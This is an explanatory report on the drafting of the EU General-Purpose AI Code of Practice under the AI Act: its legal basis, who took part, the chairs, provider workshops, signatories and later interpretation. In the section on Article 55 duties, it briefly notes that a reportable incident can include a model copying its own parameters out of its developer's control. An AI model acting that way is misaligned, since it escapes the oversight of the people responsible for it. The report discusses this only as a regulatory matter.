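# Public participation in drafting the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and whether it replaces scrutiny of individual models

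## The law behind the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that develop large, multi-purpose AI models and offer them in the European Union. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025. More than a thousand people took part in the consultations, and the European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. It sets out how these companies can meet their duties under the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The AI Office, part of the Commission, organised the drafting and now supervises the companies.

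So people outside the companies and the regulator had a say in the rules. Is that enough, or must someone other than the regulator also be able to examine the evidence for each model a company releases under those rules?

Framework-level participation means giving input on the shared rules that apply to all companies. For example, a charity might ask the drafters to add biological weapons to the list of risks that every developer must assess. Model-level scrutiny means outside examination of the evidence and reasoning for one particular model, as when a biologist reads a new model's test results and asks whether the tests were hard enough to reveal a danger. The charity could get everything it asked for and still not know whether the tests on a given model were any good. The biologist, in turn, may find that a model passes every test in a rulebook that only industry helped to write.

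### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

The duties fall on providers, the companies that develop a model and place it on the EU market. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many different products. The Act's definition sets no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is only indicative. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not covered even at 10^24 FLOP, because its task is too narrow.

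The European Commission's *Article 53*, in the consolidated wording of July 2026, lists four duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give information to businesses that build the model into their own products. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with publicly available parameters, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

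Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Examples include harm to public health, public security or fundamental rights that can spread through the many products built on one model. The Act presumes a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's lower threshold, and the Commission can designate other models. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models in this class.

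For these models the provider has four more duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces in full:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
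- keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

By the Commission's reading, a reportable incident can include a model copying its own parameters out of the company's control.

Of these eight duties, only the one on training content requires the provider to publish anything. Both articles also make any information the authorities obtain subject to the Act's confidentiality rules. Someone who read only the Act would therefore expect evidence about a model's dangers to reach the regulator but not the public.

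The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could impose fines only from 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

### Why lawmakers left the detail to a code

The instruction to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" doesn't specify which risks to assess, which tests to use, or how much remaining danger is too much. Lawmakers had little time to settle these questions. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* describes the eventual provisions as a last-minute addition on which member states had little time to agree.

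The idea of using codes came later still, in the closed final negotiations between the European Parliament and the member states. It seems to go back to a November 2023 paper in which the French, German and Italian governments argued for codes of conduct instead of untested legal rules.

EU product law usually fills in technical detail through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Standards are slow to produce, and Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, expected them "in a few years". The duties were due to start in August 2025, so lawmakers provided for a code as a stopgap and required it to be ready by 2 May 2025. A code is also easier to revise than a statute, which matters because the technology changes quickly.

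### Who may take part under Article 56

Article 56 sets the rules for drawing up a code, and much of the later dispute over access concerns its third paragraph. Under that paragraph, the AI Office "may invite all providers of general-purpose AI models", as well as national authorities, "to participate in the drawing-up of codes of practice". Other stakeholders, including campaign groups, universities and the rest of industry, "may support the process". This wording has not changed since 2024.

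Some accounts of Article 56 are imprecise. Marcelin and Apraxine write that the AI Office may encourage "the participation of relevant stakeholders", which omits the article's distinction between participating and supporting. MediaLaws says, in quotation marks, that Article 56 calls for the "involvement of all interested parties", but that phrase is not in the article. The closest wording is in the fourth paragraph, which requires the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, to aim for codes that take "due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties". Those parties include affected persons, but drafters can take account of their interests without involving them in the drafting.

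On a strict reading of "participate" and "support", providers are the participants and everyone else is there to help. But "may" governs both halves of the paragraph. The AI Office had no duty to invite providers, and the text doesn't limit what "support" can involve, so the Office could have given a consumer group the same access as a developer. The recital that explains the article is just as loose, since under it all providers "could be invited to participate" (quoted from the copy hosted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The wording gives the AI Office a basis for treating providers differently, but doesn't require it to do so or give anyone a right to a place.

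The chairs, thirteen experts, wrote the Code, but Article 56 does not provide for their role. "Independent experts" appear in it only as one example of the stakeholders who may support the process.

Under the same article, a code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including the identification of systemic risks and the procedures for assessing, managing and documenting them. The AI Office must aim to have participating companies report to it regularly on what they have done. If no adequate code had existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed its own common rules on every provider, so companies had a good reason to help produce a code.

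Article 56 gives outsiders a role only in drafting the code. Once a code exists, companies report to the AI Office, and the article does not provide for a third party to look at what they report about a particular model.

### What signing the Code does in law

Providers do not have to sign the Code, and those that do can withdraw at any time. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission maintains in its questions and answers that the Code "does not impose obligations" beyond those already in the Act, but some companies dispute this.

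Following the Code also does not prove that a company has obeyed the law. The Code's objectives include the statement that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to cop-reader.pages.dev, an unofficial online copy.

Published accounts disagree about whether signing nevertheless earns a company a "presumption of conformity", a term from EU product law meaning that the regulator assumes compliance unless it can show otherwise. CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code offers one. MediaLaws writes of a "presumption of compliance". *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* (2025), an analysis of the second draft, says the presumption begins once the AI Office finds a code adequate.

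All three are wrong on this point, as the Act's wording shows. Under Article 53(4), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Under the next sentence, only compliance with European harmonised standards "grants providers the presumption of conformity", and only as far as those standards cover the duty in question. Article 55(2) sets the same rules for models with systemic risk.

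The original 2024 text of Article 56(6) let the Commission formally approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union", but nobody had defined that phrase. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggested that general validity might let the Commission enforce the Code against companies that had never signed it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a package of amendments from July 2026, removed the Commission's power to grant a code general validity. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Recital 41 attributes the change to codes having "limited legal effect" and says they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Recitals are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively,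 but here the recital, the articles and the Commission's 2025 guidelines all agree.

The amendment left Article 53(4) referring to an "approved" code, though the formal approval procedure no longer exists. The sensible reading, given in Recital 41, is that providers can rely on a code "assessed as adequate". The AI Office and the Board published such an assessment of this Code on 1 August 2025.

If the Code carried a presumption of conformity, a provider that followed it would be treated as complying with the Act until the Commission found something wrong. As the law stands, following the Code gives a signatory only a good argument that it complies, and the Commission can still find that it kept to the Code but fell short of the Act. Whether a given model complies depends on the model itself, however many people agreed on the rules. The Act leaves that decision to the Commission, subject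 to the courts.

The Code is voluntary, but signing it affects how the Commission enforces the AI Act. For signatories, the Commission "will focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence to the code", and it may lower a fine because of commitments they have carried out. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission therefore checks signatories against the Code first, which is why companies and campaigners fought over its wording.

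### What a company must do if it does not sign

A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties and must use "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses, to show that it meets them. Meta, which develops the Llama models, refused to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

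The European Commission (2025) expects companies that do not sign the Code to report the measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the Act. It suggests a gap analysis, which compares their measures with those in the Code, so even a company that rejects the Code may end up measuring itself against it. Because the AI Office will know less about how such a company works, it may also request more information and more access to evaluate the company's models. Refusing to sign can therefore bring a company's models under closer examination, but the regulator would carry out that examination in confidence.

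### The Framework and the Model Report

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter make their case to the AI Office mainly through two documents. One is the Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), a company-wide policy that describes how the provider assesses systemic risks and reduces them to an acceptable level, which the provider itself sets in advance. Despite its name, the Framework is unrelated to framework-level participation.

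In the Safety and Security Model Report (the Model Report), the provider applies the Framework to a single model and must justify, with evidence, its conclusion that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The provider sends the report to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary.

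## How the Code was drafted, September 2024 to July 2025

The Code introduced the Framework and the Model Report, which the AI Act does not mention. Work on the Code began on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, when the AI Office invited people to join the drafting and opened a written consultation. The Office planned to finish the Code in nine months, but the work took more than eleven.

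### Who could join

Anyone with an interest in the subject could answer the consultation. To take part in the drafting itself, people had to apply by 25 August, and the AI Office then checked whether they were eligible. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set different conditions for different groups:

- Model providers needed existing or planned operations in the EU.
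- Other companies and trade associations needed the same, plus a legitimate interest in the Code. This group included downstream providers, which build another company's model into their own products.
- Civil society groups and organisations of rightsholders (people and firms that own copyright) needed a physical presence in the EU, a legitimate interest, and proof that they represented a wider group.
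- Academics, independent experts and organisations with relevant expertise could be based anywhere, but had to document their expertise.

Every organisation also had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of groups that try to influence EU policy.

A developer could join the drafting based on its plans for the European market, while a campaign group had to be present in the EU already. The AI Office reasoned that the Code affects such groups only if they are present there. The rule may have excluded fewer people than it seems to, since a foreign research organisation could apply based on its expertise instead. Individual rightsholders had a harder time joining, as the AI Office encouraged them to work through an association that represented their interests.

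The consultation closed on 18 September with 427 responses. CEPIC (2024), a trade association for picture agencies, published the breakdown after attending the meeting where the AI Office presented the first results. Industry sent 32% of the responses, rightsholders 25%, civil society 16% and academia 13%. CEPIC did not account for the remaining 14%.

Most of the industry respondents were not large AI developers. At least half of all respondents were start-ups or organisations with fewer than 49 employees. Gorwa's *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, a request to the Commission for the responses, refers to 22 documents from model providers and 11 from public authorities. The companies that would have to follow the Code thus wrote only a small part of the material the chairs started from.

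### How many people took part

Drafting formally opened on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of the plenary, the body of all approved participants. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) puts attendance at nearly 1,000.

The Commission's usual figure of "around 1000 stakeholders" counts both people and organisations. According to the European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024), almost 1,000 "organisations and individuals" had answered the call. Nearly 400 organisations were approved, a count that leaves out academics and independent experts because they took part as individuals.

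The European Commission later reported over 1,400 participants in the whole process, while Marcelin and Apraxine give nearly 1,400 for the first round alone. The higher figure may come from adding the consultation responses to the plenary's members, which gives about that total. If so, it double-counts everyone who did both. In their opening statement to *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), credited only "hundreds of participants".

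None of these figures measures how much anyone contributed. Someone who listened to one online meeting counts the same as someone who wrote detailed comments on every draft.

### The chairs and their working groups

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from academics and independent experts who had volunteered through the same call. It looked for expertise, independence and the ability to manage a large and varied group, and it aimed for a balance of countries and genders. Candidates had to declare their interests and could have no financial stake that might affect their impartiality. The work was unpaid and took time every week, with some intensive periods of drafting.

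| Working group | Subject | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (transparency), Alexander Peukert (copyright) | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2 | Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3 | Technical measures against systemic risks | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
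| 4 | Risk management and governance inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Most of the thirteen were academics or policy researchers. Bengio is a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. Peukert is a professor of copyright law, and Schaake sat in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019. Zacherl and Rajkumar had helped build the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Zacherl had earlier worked at the AI company DeepMind. Going by the biographies the European Commission published, none of the thirteen worked for a model provider when drafting began.

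Nine of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs worked on systemic risk, which concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Two worked on copyright, though rightsholders had sent a quarter of the consultation responses.

Participants could join as many working groups as they liked. The chairs of each group wrote the drafts, and participants discussed them in online meetings. The chairs then decided what to do with the comments. In the call, participants were asked to look for common ground but were given no vote on the text.

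### The AI Office, the consultants and the politicians

The AI Office approved the participants, appointed the chairs, organised the meetings and published the drafts. It also had some influence on the content. For example, Working group 2 was to base its list of systemic risks on a proposal from the office. Once the Code was finished, the same office would help decide whether it was adequate and would then supervise the companies that signed it.

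Outside contractors, including the consultancies Intellera Consulting and Wavestone, supported the process. The call described their tasks as logistical and administrative, "such as consolidating inputs and coordinating stakeholder engagement". Consolidating hundreds of comments requires some judgement about which points matter. In June 2025 two campaign groups prepared a complaint alleging that the consultancies had conflicts of interest. It was addressed to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU bodies (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

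Member states followed the work through the AI Board. The chairs presented the first draft to the Board's group on general-purpose AI on 27 November 2024 and reported to the full Board on 10 December. Further meetings with the group were due in January and March.

Article 56 gives the European Parliament no role in drawing up a code, but its members had access to the chairs through a joint working group of the internal market and civil liberties committees. The chairs presented their work to the group on 11 December 2024. Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported in May that parliamentary officials were in dispute with the Commission's legal experts over the Act's meaning. The officials thought the Code defined systemic risk so narrowly that it neglected fundamental rights and democracy. Tensions rose after informal talks with the chairs, and there were calls for the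 two legal teams to meet.

### The channels of input

People who wanted to influence the text had different means of doing so, depending on who they were.

| Channel | Who could use it | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Written consultation, July to September 2024 | Anyone | A survey, with room for extra documents |
| Plenary meetings | Approved participants; public bodies as observers | News of the process and summaries of the discussions |
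| Working group meetings | Approved participants | Polls and questions for everyone, speaking time for some |
| Written feedback on each draft | Approved participants and observers | Comments through an online form |
| Provider workshops | Model providers | Direct discussion with the chairs |
| AI Board meetings | Member states | Presentations by the chairs and discussion |
| Parliament's working group | Members of the European Parliament | Presentations by the chairs and discussion |
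| Extra workshops, announced in March 2025 | Civil society and downstream companies, by invitation | More focused discussion with the chairs |

All these channels concerned the shared rules. None gave participants evidence about a particular company's model to examine.

Hundreds of people could be on the same working group call, so few could speak. According to the European Commission's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, "a balanced set of stakeholders" would give verbal remarks, while everyone else could put questions to the chairs and take part interactively. A small organisation that wanted to make a detailed argument about the text therefore had to put it in writing.

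The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). There were about 1,000 participants, so most of them probably sent nothing. Later rounds are hard to compare with the first because they had a general form and separate forms for the working groups. The Commission holds about 229 general forms on the second draft and about 158 on the third. It holds about 150 and 107 forms, respectively, on working group 2's part of the text. Both numbers fell by roughly 30%. Participants may have been losing interest, but they also had only 19 days to comment on the third draft, compared with 27 for the second.

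Providers had all of these options as well as their own workshops. The AI Office justified the workshops by calling providers the "main addressees" of the Code, since they would have to follow it. The workshops took place in each drafting round, and the first was set for 23 October 2024, about three weeks before the first draft came out. By then, other participants had been able to join the consultation and the kick-off meeting, but not a small-group discussion with the chairs.

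The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) describes how the meeting would run. The chairs would ask guiding questions, for instance about the providers' consultation responses. The discussion would follow the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office would send "high-level" minutes to all plenary participants. A campaigner could learn from these minutes which subjects came up, but not which company had asked for a change.

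The chairs did not announce that they planned extra workshops for civil society until 11 March 2025, more than four months after the first provider workshop and after the last draft open to comment had come out. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that large technology companies used their access to weaken the Code.

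### From the first draft to publication

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024. Oliver and colleagues described it as "light in detail" and included open questions where they wanted help. The working groups discussed it the following week, and the chairs reported back to the plenary on 22 November. Written comments were due at noon on 28 November, two weeks after the draft appeared.

The chairs published the second draft on 19 December, three weeks after receiving the 354 submissions. Participants had until 15 January 2025 to comment, a period that included the Christmas holidays. The working groups on governance and copyright met on 16 and 17 January, after the deadline, so participants could not use what they learned there in their written comments.

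The chairs had planned the third draft for the week of 17 February, but it came out on 11 March. It had a simpler structure, with two commitments on transparency and copyright for all providers and 16 on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) called this the last drafting round and set a deadline of 30 March for written feedback. The timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* put the plenary meeting to sum up the round two days before that deadline.

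Ordinary participants had no further draft to comment on after 30 March. The chairs then missed the Act's 2 May deadline for the final text. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* reported that the text would arrive in early summer, and described a drafting process troubled by criticism and by intense lobbying from large technology companies.

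The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, more than three months after the last feedback deadline. The chairs finished the text out of public view during those months. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a group of members of the European Parliament complained that nobody had consulted Parliament on significant late changes, while "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft". "Reportedly" is the lawmakers' own word, and they did not say who had sent the draft. If they were right, those providers saw the text before publication and the wider plenary probably did not.

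The final version has three chapters and, by Marcelin and Apraxine's count, 40 measures. It came out 23 days before the duties began, which left companies little time to decide whether to sign and even less to change how they worked.

### Who signed

The Commission released the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, the day the AI Office and the AI Board declared the Code adequate. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI.

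The European Commission's list of September 2026 includes 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The others are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

xAI, with its partial signature, appears separately. Meta is still missing, and so are the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

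For safety, the number of signatories matters less than the presence of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which develop the strongest public models. Those three companies and xAI have agreed to report on their most advanced models in the form the Code prescribes. Many of the other signatories are small companies that may never develop a model with systemic risk, and would then never have to write a Model Report.

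### How the Code is interpreted and revised

Many of the Code's commitments can be interpreted in more than one way. By its own terms, the safety and security chapter should be interpreted according to its purpose, with a focus on assessing and reducing systemic risk, because AI develops quickly. A company should therefore not rely on a literal reading that defeats the aim of a measure. This does not settle who decides what the purpose requires in a particular case.

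The AI Office is mainly responsible for keeping the Code up to date. In the first draft, Oliver and colleagues proposed that the Office review the text regularly and encourage updates as technology, society and the risks changed. They left the procedure to later drafts. Marcelin and Apraxine add that the Office may facilitate a review in light of new standards.

A Signatory Taskforce now discusses day-to-day questions of interpretation. According to Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, the AI Office chairs it and only signatories can be members. Most signatories had joined when it began. Members discuss how to apply the commitments and may comment on the AI Office's draft guidance. They meet at least once a year, and the AI Office publishes the list of members and short summaries of the meetings, leaving out commercially confidential material.

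The taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026. CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital policy, covers the meeting in its report *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. One subject was the "marginal-risk clauses" in some companies' Frameworks, which let a company reconsider its own safety measures if a competitor releases a powerful model that may be unsafe. The AI Office told members that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable safeguards.

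How strictly the AI Office applies that advice could affect which protections a company keeps when it releases a model. During the drafting, a campaign group could send the chairs written comments on such a question, but civil society has no seat on the taskforce. The members may ask outsiders for their views, and the AI Office can still hold public consultations on its guidance, but the regular discussion of what the Code means is between the regulator and the companies it supervises.

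## The view that the drafting was open and balanced

Civil society had a larger role in writing the Code than it now has in interpreting it, though the AI Act did not guarantee it a role in either. The AI Office admitted campaigners, academics and rightsholders to the same working groups as the companies, even though Article 56 would have let it invite the providers and largely exclude everyone else.

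The EU had used a less open method for its 2018 code on disinformation, which companies drew up. Many auditors of the first version thought the companies had promised too little, according to an opinion piece in Euronews (2024). The Commission then brought in civil society and pressed the participants to accept an independent academic as chair. The piece, published before drafting of the AI Code began, argued that the AI Office had used this experience as its model.

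### Independent authors

The Commission had chairs draft the Code instead of writing it itself or leaving it to the companies. *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, Goethe University Frankfurt's account of Alexander Peukert's work as co-chair for copyright, treats this as the unusual feature of the process. The chairs were financially independent. They also didn't need a majority or a consensus, so they could keep a measure that most participants, including the companies, disliked.

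The chairs were less independent of the Commission, whose influence on the text "can hardly be overstated", according to the university. The Commission's hierarchy saw every draft before it was released, and officials sometimes gave detailed feedback. The university attributes the two-month delay in 2025 mainly to coordination between the chairs, the AI Office and other Commission departments. Much of the work after the last public comments was therefore a negotiation with officials that ordinary participants could not follow. Companies and governments can lobby those officials too, so having independent authors did not by itself protect the text from outside pressure.

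### What the chairs were aiming for

In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs listed seven drafting principles. The most detailed, proportionality, required each measure to be suitable and necessary for its purpose without placing an excessive burden on the company. Rules were to be stricter for higher risks and for uncertain risks that could cause severe harm. Small companies were to have simpler ways to comply.

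Some of these aims conflict. The chairs wanted measures specific enough for a company to know what to do, but flexible enough to outlast the current technology. If the Code named a particular test for biological risk, for example, companies would know exactly what to run, but the test might be useless a year later. The chairs therefore referred to sources that other people keep up to date, such as incident databases and technical standards. That leaves more to the judgement of the company and whoever checks its work.

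Alongside the final text, the nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for safety and security issued their own statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not say what they had given up. They still thought the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world".

The chairs had written the Code's safety and security chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and they worried that the Act's computing threshold would soon cover hundreds of models. A demanding procedure that may be reasonable for OpenAI may be excessive for a small firm whose model is far from the most advanced. The chairs wanted the Commission to solve this by covering fewer companies, for instance by raising the threshold.

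They thought the Code also needed a capable regulator. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, with faster hiring and much better pay for technical experts. They also asked for a reporting channel for whistleblowers and a review of the chapter about every two years, with outside input. They relied on the AI Office to check companies' reports on individual models and did not ask for those reports to be made public.

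### Published drafts and the reasons for changes

All three drafts were public, so even people with no right to comment could see how the text changed. The second draft was twice as long as the first and much more detailed, according to *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The chairs received 336 submissions on the second draft, nearly as many as on the first, and told participants that the feedback had been "extremely helpful, resulting in substantial changes".

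Participants had some help understanding those changes. With the third draft, the chairs launched a website with two sets of frequently asked questions and an explanatory guide, and the safety section included summaries of what had changed. These materials explained the text in general, but not what had happened to individual comments.

For example, the second draft used key performance indicators to make the commitments easier to check, and the third dropped them. In their opening statement, the chairs wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, as part of a general effort to simplify the Code. They did not say who had objected to the indicators or which arguments had persuaded them, so people who had argued for keeping the indicators could not see why they had lost.

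The chairs cannot easily explain such decisions, because all of them signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from revealing details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing.

Wide attendance does not prove that participants influenced the code, and even active participation is hard to trace to a result. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, presented its views to the working groups "on multiple occasions", according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). To show that her presentations influenced the code, one would need to find a change she asked for and rule out that the chairs made it for another reason.

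### Direct talks with companies

Besides the AI Office's own justification, there is a practical argument for holding separate workshops with providers. Only the developer of an unreleased model knows how long a proposed test would take or whether its engineers could carry it out. The Code is also voluntary, so it would have achieved little if no major developer had been willing to sign it.

Other groups could ask the chairs for separate meetings, and Peukert received many such requests from AI companies and others. The AI Office encouraged these conversations, and Goethe University reports that they produced "several meaningful clarifications". Peukert kept a public diary of them because they could also lead to undue influence.

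Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* records meetings with one of the Code's authors. It names the other party for 26 meetings between November 2024 and June 2025, not counting lectures and conference talks.

| Group | Meetings | Who |
|---|---|---|
| AI and software companies | 9 | OpenAI (twice), Adobe, Alibaba, Amazon, Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney |
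| Rightsholders | 5 | The German press agency dpa (twice), Getty Images, a music publishers' confederation, a scientific publishers' association |
| Academics | 4 | Members of the European Copyright Society (twice), other researchers |
| Governments | 4 | Germany (twice), Italy, Finland |
| Technology trade associations | 2 | AI Chamber, Bitkom |
| Non-profit groups and think tanks | 2 | Open Future Foundation, Lisbon Council |

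Companies and their trade associations had 11 of the 26 meetings, about twice as many as rightsholders. Rightsholders still had real access, including after written comments closed on 30 March 2025. OpenAI and dpa both discussed the third draft with Peukert in April, and Alibaba and the scientific publishers met him in May.

This is good evidence that the copyright talks were open to more than AI companies. But copyright is where we would most expect balance, because many of the AI companies' opponents are businesses with lawyers and lobbyists. Groups worried about discrimination or biological weapons have no such industry behind them, and the diary doesn't cover the safety chapter. It also lists only meetings that took place, so it can't show whether Peukert turned anyone down.

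### How participants and observers judged the result

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose founders include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, was the most enthusiastic participant. It contributed to all four working groups and commented on several drafts. In *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, it reports that the final text reflected most of its recommendations. It calls the chairs' efforts to respond to feedback "impressive" and the process a "valuable precedent". It particularly welcomes the wider range of systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and the requirement that outsiders evaluate some models.

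Partnership on AI doesn't list which of its recommendations succeeded, and other participants may have made the same ones. Given its founders, its satisfaction is also weak evidence of how groups opposed to the industry fared.

The assessment by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video and other media, is a better test of this view because the group had criticised the third draft. In March 2025, it and other groups objected to that draft's narrow definition of systemic risk, weaker human rights protections and retreat from outside evaluation as the default. In WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), its policy manager, Bruna Martins dos Santos, called the final version "more balanced" than the drafts. She still thought the Commission had put private-sector interests ahead of civil society's requests, and WITNESS criticised the closed-door talks with industry.

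The definition of systemic risk moved in the direction WITNESS wanted after the group complained. That fits the view that civil society had influence, but parliamentary officials were pressing the same point that spring and may have caused the change.

WITNESS also credits the Code with things it does not contain. It praises a duty to produce "detailed, publicly accessible documentation" of how models are built, but the Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of that documentation. WITNESS is inconsistent on outside evaluation too, regretting the lack of a stronger requirement and then welcoming mandatory third-party audits. Its approval of the final text is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

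People outside the drafting also saw value in the Code. In *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief for the European think tank Interface, Prović (2025) called it the world's first major effort to turn broad AI safety principles into enforceable measures. She added that its success would depend on political will and the regulator's capacity to enforce it. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) acknowledges "much drama and criticism" during the drafting but expects the Code to be valuable for global governance. Some members of the European Parliament complained about late changes, but those who had led the work on the Act welcomed the text as a compromise that kept its core protections despite intense lobbying.

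Industry's complaints also support the defenders' case. After the third draft, Project DISCO's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, on a blog run by a technology trade association, warned of "regulatory overreach" that could put signatories at a disadvantage. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only part of it. If companies had dictated the text, they would have had less reason to object. But lobbyists have an incentive to complain about any draft, hoping to improve the next one, so their complaints don't show that they lost the argument over a particular measure.

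### The comparison with standards bodies

The chairs finished the Code in under a year. Harmonised standards, the usual alternative to a code, are taking longer for another part of the AI Act, the rules on "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. CEN and CENELEC, the two private bodies writing those standards, set up a joint committee for AI in June 2021. None of its standards had taken legal effect under the Act by February 2026, when the European Commission described the committee's work to the European Ombudsman.

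A process that lasts for years is expensive to follow. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the organisations it funds to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment still struggle with the length and cost of taking part. Its grants cover most of their costs, and the consumer group ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds. A campaign group without such a grant could comment on the Code through an online form.

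The standards committee is also less transparent than the Code's drafting process. Its working documents are not public, and even its internal platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Outsiders can comment on a draft standard only at a public enquiry, after the experts have finished it. For the Code, the Commission published each draft and the chairs' names and biographies.

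Corporate Europe Observatory, which also criticised the drafting of the Code, complained to the European Ombudsman about the standards process in July 2025. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September with the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, which records the group's concern that big technology companies dominated the committee and that nobody published the members' interests.

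The Commission replied that, according to a survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so the public cannot check them. The Commission also opposed applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude AI companies and the expertise the committee needs. The drafting of the Code shows a way to avoid that problem, since the AI Office required the authors to be independent and let the companies advise them.

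The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, announced her decision on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them and is working to involve more of civil society, but she urged it to press the standards bodies to be more transparent. Her inquiry did not cover the Code, so the decision is not evidence for or against the way the Code was drafted.

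The standards bodies do have some advantages. They work under a detailed EU regulation, whereas the drafting of the Code relied on Article 56 alone, as a post on Verfassungsblog (2025) points out. They also aim for consensus, which gives a persistent objector some bargaining power that no participant in the Code had. The speed of the Code's drafting made it cheaper to take part, but it left a small organisation only two weeks to study and answer the first draft.

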